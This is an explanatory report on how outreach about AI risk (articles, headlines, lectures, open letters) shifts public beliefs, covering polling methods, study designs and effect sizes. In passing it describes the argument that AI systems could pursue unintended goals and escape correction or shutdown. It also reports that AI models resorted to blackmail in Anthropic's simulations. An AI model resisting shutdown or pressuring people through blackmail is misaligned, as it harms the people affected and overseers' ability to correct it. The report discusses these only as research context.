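# How much outreach changes public beliefs about AI risk

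## Which beliefs can outreach change, and how is a change measured?

Outreach about AI risk is deliberate effort to tell the public about the harms that AI may cause. It includes articles, books, videos, public lectures, open letters, advertisements and street campaigns. News coverage that would have appeared anyway doesn't count, though a reader who sees both in the same week will hardly distinguish them. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* uses the term more broadly to include storytelling and cultural work, and ties it to the goal of growing an AI safety movement. But a movement can grow without the wider public changing its mind, so the effect on beliefs needs separate evidence. Each time a person reads, watches or hears a message counts as one exposure.

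The harms range from familiar ones, such as lost jobs, fraud, and deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people), to existential risk, which is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. The usual argument for existential risk is that companies may build systems more capable than people, that these systems may pursue goals their makers did not intend, and that nobody may then be able to correct them or switch them off.

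Americans see a higher risk of some AI harms than of others. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction (reported by The Pulse of NH in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Beliefs about different harms can also move in opposite directions. YouGov (2025) found that concern about AI ending the human race had grown since March of that year, while the share of Americans who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry had shrunk. A study that measures only general attitudes to "AI risk" therefore cannot show which of these beliefs a message has changed.

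### Six outcomes

Even a campaign only about extinction could bring AI to mind as a danger, raise people's estimate of how likely extinction is, make them worry, move the issue up their list of priorities, win their support for a policy, or get them to act. Achieving one of these effects does not guarantee any of the others.

Awareness is whether a person names AI as a possible cause of catastrophe without prompting. According to *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the Existential Risk Observatory has measured this since December 2022 by asking Americans to list three events, most probable first, that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". Answers that mention robots or computers count as awareness, but answers that mention only technology do not. YouGov's survey *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead let respondents tick up to three possible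 causes on a list. People who would not have thought of AI unaided can still tick it, so the two methods should not give the same number.

Estimated probability seems the most precise of the six. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people who came to a talk at Harvard what probability they put on "future AI advances causing human extinction" or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Respondents chose among seven bands, from under 5% to above 95%. They were told to assume that AI companies would go ahead largely unimpeded, which Kestin and Soares acknowledge may have raised the answers. Without that condition, each respondent would make their own assumption about what governments will do, and the researcher would not know what it was.

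Worry is harder to measure. In spring 2023, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about the possibility that AI will end the human race, and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) noted that a person may answer "very concerned" to this kind of question because extinction seems likely, because it would be terrible, or because the thought makes them anxious. Elsey and Moss, who work at the think tank Rethink Priorities, instead asked how much people worry in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. They estimated that same spring that 72% of US adults worry only a little or not at all. How worried the public appears to be therefore depends on which question is asked.

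The best-known survey question about whether AI risk should be a priority began as outreach. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ..." (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included prominent AI scientists, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisation hoped to make it easier to voice such concerns and to show how many experts shared them. Pollsters have since asked people whether they agree or disagree with the sentence.

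A respondent can agree that any number of things are global priorities, but a ranking forces a choice among them. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and ranked AI as a top issue. That is roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction, hardly more than the 6% among voters in general. The figures are rounded and the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think that people who consider extinction more probable also give AI a higher priority.

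Measured support for a policy depends on how much the survey question says about the policy's drawbacks. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentioned none and used a seven-point scale of agreement that AI "requires regulation". Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% of Americans would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In the same September poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, but only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. People who worry about survival evidently don't all want the same policy. An experiment that used the question about safety standards would find a small effect however good the persuasive message was, because nearly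 everyone already agrees.

Action means writing to a legislator, giving money, joining a group, or changing one's vote or career. None of the surveys named above reports a figure for it, and pollsters seldom ask about it in connection with AI. They could ask, for example, whether respondents have contacted an elected official about AI in the past month. For now, people who claim that outreach leads to action are mostly inferring it from attitudes, and the gap between expecting extinction and ranking AI as an important issue suggests that this inference can be weak.

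### Unlikely, and still a priority

Two polls by Rethink Priorities show the outcomes diverging within a single population. The organisation surveyed 2,444 US adults on 14 April 2023 and another 2,407 on 2 and 3 June, just after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement. Both samples came from Prolific, an online pool of paid volunteers, and the researchers statistically adjusted the answers to resemble those of all US adults. The April figures below come from Elsey and Moss, and the June figures come from Rethink Priorities (2023).

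| Outcome | Month | Estimated answers of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | April | 9% call extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, 22% within 50 years |
| Probability | April | 4% pick AI as the likeliest cause of human extinction, 42% pick nuclear war |
| Probability | June | Chance of extinction from AI by 2100: average 26%, median 15%, commonest answer about 1%; 13% of people say zero |
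| Worry | April | 72% worry little or not at all in daily life |
| Worry | June | 68% worry little or not at all in daily life |
| Priority | June | 59% agree with the Center for AI Safety's sentence, 26% disagree, 12% are neutral |
| Policy | April | 51% support a pause on some AI research, 25% oppose it |
| Policy | April | 70% want a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, 21% do not |

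In the June estimates, Americans put the chance of extinction at 26% on average, but half gave 15% or less, and the most common answer was about 1%. A minority who gave very high numbers pulled the average up. The public will therefore sound more alarmed when an advocate quotes the average than when a sceptic quotes the most common answer.

Some people who think extinction from AI is unlikely still agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority. In April, 22% of adults called extinction within fifty years at least moderately likely, while in June, 59% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Even if all of the 22% agreed, that would leave about 37% of adults who agreed without thinking extinction within fifty years was moderately likely. This figure is approximate because the polls used different samples and were seven weeks apart. The June poll alone gives a smaller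 but more reliable minimum. In that poll, 59% agreed and about half put the probability at 15% or lower, so at least 9% must have done both.

A person who gives extinction a 1% chance may still reasonably think the risk deserves a lot of attention, because everybody would die. People buy fire insurance on similar grounds, since a fire is unlikely but would do a lot of damage.

People can also disagree with the CAIS statement without denying that AI could cause extinction. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities showed the statement to a new sample and sorted the written reasons of the 31.2% who disagreed into themes. The most common reason, given in 36% of the answers, was that other problems matter more, especially climate change. Only 23.4% denied that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% said that AI was not a threat yet. Respondents could give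 more than one reason. Outreach that argues for a higher probability of extinction addresses some of these objections, but someone who considers climate change more urgent could accept that argument and still disagree with the statement.

### Four designs

These figures measure levels of belief, so none of them shows that anyone changed their mind. Researchers use four main study designs to measure changes in belief.

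The cheapest way to measure a change in belief is a before-and-after study. A researcher asks an audience the same question before and after delivering a message, then averages the differences between each person's two answers. Kestin and Soares did this at their Harvard talk. The result shows that these people's answers changed over about an hour, but not why. The arguments may have convinced them, or there may be a demand effect, in which respondents change their answers because they guess what the researcher wants to hear. People who have just heard a speaker argue that AI could kill everyone know which answers the speaker would prefer when they get the same form again. Anonymous answers reduce this pressure but don't remove it, as Kestin and Soares note of their own survey. People who choose to attend a lecture on extinction may also respond quite differently from those who stayed home.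 And anyone who leaves early, perhaps unconvinced, never fills in the second form.

Some researchers skip the initial measurement and ask people afterwards whether their views changed. Wilson had 100 people in the United States read one of four short texts about AI risk, then asked whether the reading had affected their concern about catastrophic risks. 79% said it had made them more concerned. But the form offered one option for less concern, one for no change and three for more concern, so someone choosing at random would have reported greater concern 60% of the time. That is a harsh comparison, since most participants presumably did read the text, but the options still favoured the answer that the texts encouraged. Wilson also had no comparison group that read nothing.

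A randomised experiment provides that group. The researcher recruits a sample and randomly assigns each person to see either the message or an unrelated text or nothing at all. Everybody then answers the same questions, and the researcher subtracts one group's average from the other's. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, apart from chance differences, in everything else that could affect the answers, including earlier opinions, the week's news and careless answering. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, the message caused the difference.

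A difference between the groups may also come from something that accompanied the message. Random assignment does not remove demand effects, because only the people who saw the message can infer from it what the study hopes to find. Participants, unlike newspaper readers, are also paid to read to the end. The design therefore measures how a message affects people who actually take it in, usually within minutes, but not how many people would do so of their own accord. Selective dropout can also reintroduce differences between the groups if a long or irritating text drives some participants away and the control text does not.

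Careful wording helps with the demand problem. When Elsey and Moss asked about a pause on AI research, they said that "some" technology leaders had signed an open letter in favour and that others disagreed. One version of YouGov's question mentioned more than a thousand signatories. Elsey and Moss found 51% support, while YouGov found 58% to 61%, depending on the version. The gap can't all be attributed to wording, because the samples differed and one of YouGov's versions also mentioned the opposition but found 60% support.

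Elsey and Moss also tried to check indirectly whether respondents were answering honestly. They asked people to guess what share of the population thinks extinction from AI within ten years is at least moderately likely, reasoning that a person who hides an embarrassing belief may still attribute it to others. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% said they held the belief themselves. Some respondents may have been hiding the belief, or people may just overestimate how alarmed others are. Elsey and Moss could not tell which from their data.

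Experimenters can randomise participants and also measure their attitudes before the treatment, as *Governing Artificial Intelligence* did with four questions. This baseline lets the analyst subtract existing differences between people, which makes small effects easier to see. However, the early questions also alert every participant to the subject of the study.

An experiment that ends after ten minutes leaves open whether the effect survives the weekend. A panel with later waves is the remedy. The researcher randomises and measures as before, then contacts the same people again after days or weeks, without repeating the message, and compares the two groups each time. If the gap between them narrows, the effect is decaying. (Pollsters also use the word panel for a standing pool of volunteers from which they draw samples. A survey on such a panel need not follow the same individuals.)

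Dropout from follow-up surveys can make a message seem to have an effect when it has none. Suppose a message changes no one's mind. In both the message group and the control group, half the people put the chance of extinction at 5% and half at 35%, so each group averages 20%. The message annoys the people who said 5%, and a third of them decline the follow-up survey, while no one leaves the control group. The remaining people in the message group average 23%, so the message appears to have raised estimates by three percentage points.

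News events can also make the effect of outreach harder to measure, because they expose the control group to similar messages. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 69% of Americans had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. A control group from that month would hardly have counted as unexposed. When the gap between two groups closes over several weeks, the people who saw the outreach message may have forgotten it, or the control group may have learned the same thing from the news. To distinguish these explanations, a study needs to report the averages for both groups, not just the gap between them.

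The last of the four designs is a time series of polls, which tracks the opinion of the whole population rather than the effect of individual messages. A pollster asks the same question at intervals, each time of a fresh sample. This is the only one of the four designs that can show whether national opinion has moved, but it is the weakest at showing why. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The "more concerned" share rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. In those eight months millions of people tried ChatGPT, an open letter called for a pause in AI development, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, and newspapers reported on all of it, so polls can't show how much each contributed to the 14-point rise.

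Whether a survey detects a change in beliefs also depends on which question is used. Pew's "more concerned" share stayed almost flat, at 51% in August 2024 and 52% in June 2026, but over the same period the share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% to 71%.

Rethink Priorities ran one poll in April, before the statement appeared, and another in June, three or four days after it. A randomly chosen adult from the June poll had a 52% chance of being more worried than one from the April poll, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no difference. This suggests that the statement had made almost no difference to everyday worry by then. The polls can't show whether people's probability estimates changed, because Rethink Priorities used verbal categories in April and percentages in June.

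Such switches are common, which is one reason why, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes, comparable long-run data on AI opinion are rare. Combining results from different pollsters does not solve the problem. Rethink Priorities found 59% agreement with the Center for AI Safety's sentence in June 2023. A month later YouGov, polling voters for the AI Policy Institute, found 70%, a figure that Kestin and Soares cite. The difference is weak evidence that opinion changed, because one survey covered adults and the other voters. AI Impacts also warns that the AI Policy Institute is an advocacy organisation and that Rethink Priorities may have an agenda too. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) used a better method, putting the same core questions on AI to about 1,300 adults in the spring and again in the summer and publishing both sets of answers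 together.

Even a perfect series of polls has sampling error. The 95% margin of error for a percentage *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 300 respondents and an answer near 50%, the margin is almost six points either way, and the margin for the difference between two such polls is about eight points.

### Noise that looks like persuasion

Someone asked today and again tomorrow for the probability that AI will cause human extinction may well give two different answers, even if nothing has happened in between, because they never had a settled number and made one up each time.

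Some people's estimates of AI risk will rise after a lecture even if the lecture has no effect. Suppose 30% of people would give a different answer if asked twice with no message in between, half of them moving up and half down. In an audience of 100, 15 people would then leave an ineffective lecture with a higher estimate and 15 with a lower one. The organisers could truthfully report that 15% became more concerned or that 15% became less concerned, but the first kind of report is more common.

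Symmetric noise moves as many people up as down on average, so comparing upward movers with downward movers corrects for it. If 30 people in the audience move up and 10 move down, the surplus of 20 is the part that such noise would not be expected to produce. A smaller surplus can easily arise by chance. If 30 people each move in a random direction, they will split 20 to 10, or more unevenly, about one time in ten. At the Harvard talk, 29 attendees moved up and 6 moved down, which is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a demand effect would also produce a surplus of upward movers.

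This comparison can mislead when it covers only people selected by their first answers. Noise is symmetric across a whole audience, but people who began in the lowest band, under 5%, cannot move down, so noise can only move them up. If a quarter of these sceptics raise their estimates after a lecture, the cause may be persuasion or just noise, and we can't tell which without a comparison group of sceptics who heard no lecture.

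### How large is a change?

In the earlier example, 30 people in an audience of 100 moved up and 10 moved down. If each of them moved by ten percentage points, the gains add up to 300 points and the losses to 100. The net gain is 200 points across 100 people, so the average estimate rises by two points.

The same event can be reported as "30% of the audience became more concerned" or "the average estimate rose by two points." The first figure sounds much larger because it leaves out everyone who became less concerned and counts a slight shift the same as a large one. The average accounts for the direction and size of each change, but it can't distinguish a slight shift in many people from a large shift in a few. A good study reports both figures, along with the share who became less concerned.

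Two points on a percentage scale cannot be set beside, say, a third of a point on a seven-point scale. For that purpose researchers compute a standardised effect, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers, which measures how widely individuals differ from one another:

*d* = (average of the message group − average of the control group) / standard deviation

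Suppose the message group puts the probability of extinction at 31% on average, the control group puts it at 26%, and the standard deviation is 25 points. Then *d* = 5/25 = 0.2. Suppose another experiment measures support for regulation on a seven-point scale and finds averages of 5.3 and 5.0, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Then *d* = 0.3/1.5, which is also 0.2. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the answers follow a bell curve and *d* is 0.2, a random person who saw the message has about a 56% chance of scoring higher than a random person who did not. The two-point rise in the lecture audience, with the same standard deviation of 25, gives a *d* of 0.08, or a 52% chance.

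In a before-and-after study, the effect size depends on whether the analyst divides the average shift by the standard deviation of people's answers or of their changes. People who start high mostly stay high, so changes vary less than answers, and dividing by the standard deviation of changes gives a larger effect. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 and the correlation between first and second answers is 0.8, the changes have a standard deviation of about 16. A five-point shift is then an effect of 0.32 instead of 0.2.

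Standardised effects are poorly suited to estimates of extinction risk. Rethink Priorities thought it very unlikely that an average and a standard deviation would describe these estimates well, because many people answer near zero while a few give very high numbers. In a group of 100, one person who moves from 1% to 100% raises the average by about one percentage point. Studies should therefore report the median and the full distribution of answers alongside any standardised effect on this outcome.

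Other statistics are described in the same terms but measure something else. Wilson reports Cohen's *f* values of 0.228 for concern and 0.176 for support for regulation, and interprets the first as a moderate impact on people's concern. But *f* in that study measures how much the four texts differed from one another, so it would be zero if all four had been highly and equally persuasive. With four groups of 25 readers, chance alone typically produces a value of about 0.18. These values don't show whether reading any of the texts is more effective than reading none. Testing that requires a control group and, if the effect is small, a large sample. Testing whether a second exposure adds anything to the first requires an even larger sample.

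## How much does one article or a few headlines change beliefs?

After reading five headlines about existential risk, people rate AI's capability to cause a catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. Full articles about AI's harms have shifted answers by as much as 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but mostly on questions about AI in general. Support for regulation has moved less. These estimates come from randomised experiments in which people answered questions minutes after reading.

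Apart from one study published in 2021, the experiments on AI messages took place between 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and spring 2026. Later participants may already have known arguments that were new to earlier ones, so an effect measured in 2023 may not hold today.

### Five headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reported three experiments with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants saw five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI's existential threats, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that writing quality would not differ between groups.

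Headlines about existential risk from AI raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 points in June, on a five-point scale. An average rise of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of readers moved up one point, or that one reader in sixteen moved from the bottom of the scale to the top, while everyone else stayed the same.

It is less clear which belief changed. Participants judged "how likely you think it is AI will cause or be capable of causing" the harm. A person who thinks AI could destroy humanity, but trusts governments to prevent it, might reasonably answer high or low. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after their February study and added separate questions about how likely each harm was within ten years and how much it would matter. However, the regression estimates their article gives for existential risk all concern capability.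 They are good evidence that headlines make AI seem more dangerous, but weaker evidence that headlines make people think extinction is more likely.

In June, some questions about capability used a ten-point scale, and the effect on those answers was 0.31 points. That is about 3% of the distance from the bottom of the scale to the top, compared with about 6% for the 0.25-point effect on the five-point scale. The ten-point result also failed a statistical correction that the five-point results passed.

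The correction accounts for the number of tests. A P-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the message had no effect, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If headlines had no effect, 69 tests at that threshold would produce three or four apparent effects on average, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁹, or about 97%, if the tests were independent. Registering hypotheses stops researchers from inventing them afterwards, but it doesn't reduce the number of tests.

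Hoes and Gilardi corrected for running several tests, using a less strict method than multiplying every P-value by the number of tests. The correction raised the P-value for the ten-point question from 0.04 to 0.25, while the five-point results came out at 0.00 (rounded) and 0.01. I don't take the ten-point result as proof that there was no effect, since the same study found one with the five-point scale. The effect is probably small enough that whether a sample of this size can detect it depends on the answer format.

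I am more concerned that no group read neutral headlines about AI. The control group read nothing, so the people who saw existential headlines differed from it both in having read warnings and in having just thought about AI. Five headlines about new data centres might also have made AI seem more powerful. The group that read about AI's benefits is only a partial substitute for a neutral group, because good news may push answers in the other direction. Demand effects are also possible, because five headlines about catastrophe make the study's subject fairly easy to guess.

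### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics say existential risk outreach does damage even when it persuades people. They argue that attention is limited, and that warnings about extinction draw it away from biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography, which hurt people now. Some add that this suits technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments mainly to test this argument about attention, which they call the distraction hypothesis.

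In February, people who had read existential headlines rated AI's capability to cause immediate harms 0.18 points higher than the control group did, although the hypothesis implied they would care less about such harms. That difference remained statistically significant after correction. The June difference, 0.12 points, did not.

The best evidence that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms came from the May study, where they lowered the rated impact of those harms by 0.42 points out of ten, with a corrected P-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The June study, which had more participants, found a rise of 0.11 points that chance could easily explain. The headlines' estimated effect on the rated likelihood of immediate harms was positive in both months, but neither estimate was statistically significant after correction. Participants rated immediate harms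 as more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

Headlines about extinction don't seem to make ordinary readers care less about present harms, at least in the few minutes after reading them. But the critics worry mainly about legislators, journalists and funders. A survey respondent can rate both risks highly without giving anything up, while legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money.

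Some looser evidence also shows that attention to AI's present harms did not collapse after the many extinction warnings of spring 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI systems, $1.33 million over three years, more than in any of its earlier grants to the group. We can't know what Biden or the foundation would have done without the warnings.

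### Fear and hope

Earlier, apparently in the summer of 2023, a master's student at Oxford tested three whole articles on 1,200 Americans, with a control group that read none. All three explained that AI was advancing fast and that future systems might cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by escaping control. The fearful version ended there, the hopeful one focused on promising efforts to reduce the risk, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

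The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale, 9% of those who read the fearful article called the existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. With about 300 people in each group, that is roughly 27 people instead of 6. The share more than quadrupled, but 91% of people who had just read the fearful article still did not choose that rating. The share who called the risk "extremely low" was a third of the control group's.

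Fear was less clearly the best choice for raising support for policy. The student used Rethink Priorities' question about a federal agency for AI, and all three articles raised support for one. The hopeful article raised it most on average, but the differences between the three were small enough to be chance. Support for a six-month pause on some AI development rose most after the fearful article. People who read the fearful or hopeful article were also slightly more likely to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about the risks within six months, though saying so is weak evidence that they would do it.

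The student also asked readers what they had felt. Readers who felt more fear rated the risk higher, although the fearful article had less effect than it otherwise would have because readers found it less credible. Support for regulation depended partly on whether people thought regulation would work. These findings are weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because the student randomised the articles and not the emotions. Someone who already worries about AI may be more frightened by an article and also rate the risk as high, even if the fright didn't change their beliefs.

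The student acknowledged other reasons for caution. The study tested many things without firm hypotheses, and choosing a statistical analysis was difficult. The student also wrote only one article for each tone, so the articles may have differed in more than tone. I would trust the finding that reading an article had more effect than reading none, but I'm much less confident in the ranking of the three articles.

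### Articles about everyday harms

A larger American experiment in May 2024 used mock newspaper articles of a little over 400 words. One described AI improving health care, making streets safer and work more efficient, and personalising teaching. The other described problems in each of the same areas, including errors, surveillance and pupils who never learn to write. Everyone first read a one-sentence definition of AI, and the control group read nothing more.

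The negative article lowered expectations of AI's effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, and the positive one raised them by 0.40. Support for further development of AI fell by 0.67 after the negative article and rose by 0.24 after the positive one. The published results give the same two numbers for views on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Agreement that scientists should understand all the possible problems before they release more AI applications rose by 0.31 points after the negative article.

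These effects are large for a few minutes of reading, but they concern everyday harms. The article didn't argue that AI could cause human extinction, so the 0.80 can't be used to predict the effect of an article that did.

The effects may also be somewhat inflated. The researchers removed anyone in the two article groups who spent less than thirty seconds on the text, but the control group had no article, so its hasty members stayed in. Hasty readers may well differ from patient ones in how they answer questions about AI. The final groups had 1,330 people in the control condition, 877 in the negative and 829 in the positive. The article groups may be smaller because of the thirty-second rule, or because the researchers assigned more people to the control group from the start.

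The articles changed views on regulation much less than they changed general opinion of AI. The negative article raised the perceived importance of federal regulation by 0.21 points, and the positive one made no detectable difference. In an experiment on 2,142 Americans, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that good news did reduce support for regulation, but that news was about AI's effect on the environment.

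*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman and colleagues, 2021), an experiment from before ChatGPT, tested far shorter texts than these two. One group read a single sentence warning that AI brings dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55% in that group, 58% among people who read no such sentence, and 59% among people who read a sentence about social progress. Adding pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

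### Briefing packets in 2026

In the most recent of these experiments, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether readers think differently about AI when a text describes it in human terms, for example by writing that a model "thinks". They found little or no effect. To check that their method could detect a change, they gave another group a packet of warnings about AI, which they called "Doomsday".

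The packet contained seven or eight pages from three sources: an overview of catastrophic AI risks from the Center for AI Safety, a New York Times article on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail. The researchers recruited participants between January and May 2026 and analyzed only those who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly. Ninety-seven of the people who read this packet did so.

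Among people who read the warnings, the average rating of AI's impact on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale. The other four groups read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems, and their ratings rose by between 0.05 and 0.13. If the average of those rises, 0.10, is the effect of simply reading several pages about AI, the warnings lowered the rating by about half a point. The effect therefore remained in a comparison that Hoes and Gilardi's design lacks. Confidence that testing can make AI systems safe also fell by 0.32 among those who read the warnings, while it rose in the neutral groups. Beliefs about AI replacing human workers hardly changed.

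People who read the Doomsday packet ended up more worried about losing human control of AI than people who read neutral packets. Their average agreement with statements about losing control fell by 0.14, but it fell by 0.29 to 0.75 in the neutral groups. Without those groups for comparison, the 0.14 drop would have suggested that the packet made people less worried. Agreement fell in every group because Hou and colleagues, to avoid repeating themselves, used different statements before and after the reading, and the later ones were harder to accept. One of the earlier statements was that people may rely too much on AI for important decisions, and one of the later ones was that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced systems off.

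The study had only 97 readers, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. The participants were also younger than the general population, and none had a background in computer science. Still, the result suggests that the public could still be alarmed after three years of headlines. We don't know how people would respond now, because all of these experiments predate September 2026, when most Americans were following the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

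### One argument at a time

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* reports on a small poll that its organisers call scrappy. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one short argument, and then estimated it again. In the main round of 500 people, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it.

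Of the 500 people, 100 (20%) moved up and 75 (15%) moved down. If those 175 people had each been equally likely to move up or down, they would split at least this unevenly about one time in fourteen, so the surplus of upward movers is only suggestive. People who answered with a slider moved more in both directions, presumably because it is hard to pick the same number twice.

AI Impacts also included a dummy argument, presented as an explanation of how AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It did poorly at raising estimates, though two of the real arguments did worse, and participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. Either participants were not reading closely, or they took "compelling" to mean something other than giving them a reason to expect catastrophe.

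In an earlier round that listed counterarguments below each argument, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. The sample is tiny, but the reversal matters because people outside experiments do come across counterarguments, and none of the headlines, articles or packets described above included any.

Figures like these don't fit well with people's own accounts of how much their views changed. In Wilson's pilot study, 52% of readers reported becoming moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after a three-minute article on superintelligence. I doubt the article was that much better than AI Impacts' arguments. It is easier to tell a researcher that you are much more concerned than to give a number before reading and a much higher one afterwards. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, concern rose after each of several stories among 1,794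 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, but that rise is also a before-and-after difference, with the weaknesses of such comparisons.

### The effects on a common scale

We can compare the results by dividing each change by the distance between the bottom and top of its scale. A change of 0.28 on a five-point scale is 0.28/4, or 7% of the range. For standardised effects, we also need a standard deviation.

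Sometimes the P-value gives it away. In the mock-article experiment, the rise of 0.21 in support for regulation had a P-value of 0.008, which corresponds to an effect about 2.65 times its standard error. The standard error must therefore have been about 0.079. It is also equal to

standard deviation × √(1/1,330 + 1/877),

which makes the standard deviation about 1.8 and the standardised effect 0.21/1.8, or about 0.12. The other values in the last column are rougher. They rest on assumed standard deviations of 1.25 on five-point scales, 2.6 on the ten-point scale, 1.5 for expectations in the mock-article experiment and 25 points for probabilities.

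| Experiment | Message | Outcome | Change | Share of range | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bingaman and colleagues | One sentence | Support for developing AI | −3 percentage points | 3% | 0.06 |
| AI Impacts | One argument | Probability of extinction or disempowerment | +1.3 percentage points | 1% | 0.05 |
| Hoes and Gilardi, February 2024 | Five headlines | AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 of 5 | 7% | 0.2 |
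| Hoes and Gilardi, June 2024 | Five headlines | The same, five-point scale | +0.25 of 5 | 6% | 0.2 |
| Hoes and Gilardi, June 2024 | Five headlines | The same, ten-point scale | +0.31 of 10 | 3% | 0.1 |
| Mock articles, May 2024 | About 400 words | Expected effects of AI on daily life | −0.80 of 7 | 13% | 0.5 |
| Mock articles, May 2024 | About 400 words | Importance of regulation | +0.21 of 7 | 4% | 0.1 |
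| Hou and colleagues, 2026 | Seven to eight pages | AI's impact on society, compared with neutral packets | −0.50 of 5 | 13% | 0.4 |

We can't tell from the table how much length matters, because the longer texts also came with different questions. Their largest effects are on broad opinions of AI, which any unfavourable article can lower. The only row about the probability of catastrophe shows the smallest effect.

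Political scientists have measured the effects of persuasion far more often than AI researchers have. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) pooled 49 field experiments. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have zero effect on which candidate Americans choose in general elections. Votes are hard to change because most people in a general election already know which party they support. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) used a test closer to the AI experiments. They showed 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign to about 34,000 people in 59 survey experiments. The average advertisement changed a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, a fifth of the change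 Hoes and Gilardi found for headlines.

One explanation is that by 2016 Americans had made up their minds about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, while few have settled views on existential risk from AI. That would help outreach, at least until opinions settle. But Coppock, Hill and Vavreck averaged over dozens of advertisements, good and bad, whereas most of the AI experiments tested one or two texts. AI Impacts came closest to their approach by averaging over ten real arguments. It found an average effect of 1.3 points out of 100, which is about the same share of the scale as the effect of an ordinary campaign advertisement.

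## Does a longer introduction change beliefs more than a short one?

A longer introduction to AI risk probably changes beliefs somewhat more than a short one, but the later minutes seem to add much less than the first. The evidence on AI risk itself is thin. In the surveys where longer articles persuaded people more, the articles differed in more than length, and an experiment that randomly varied how much people read found a difference small enough to be due to chance. Better evidence that more material persuades more comes from conversations about British politics.

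### Seventeen articles and videos

In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory ran ten surveys of 50 American or Dutch residents each. Each group read or watched a different news item about AI as a threat to humanity and answered the same questions before and after. In April 2023, the organisation ran seven more surveys of 50 Americans each.

Awareness counted as raised if AI entered a participant's list of three possible causes of extinction or moved up the list. In December, awareness rose for 40% of participants on average, ranging from 26% to 64% across groups. Participants' average estimate of the probability of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

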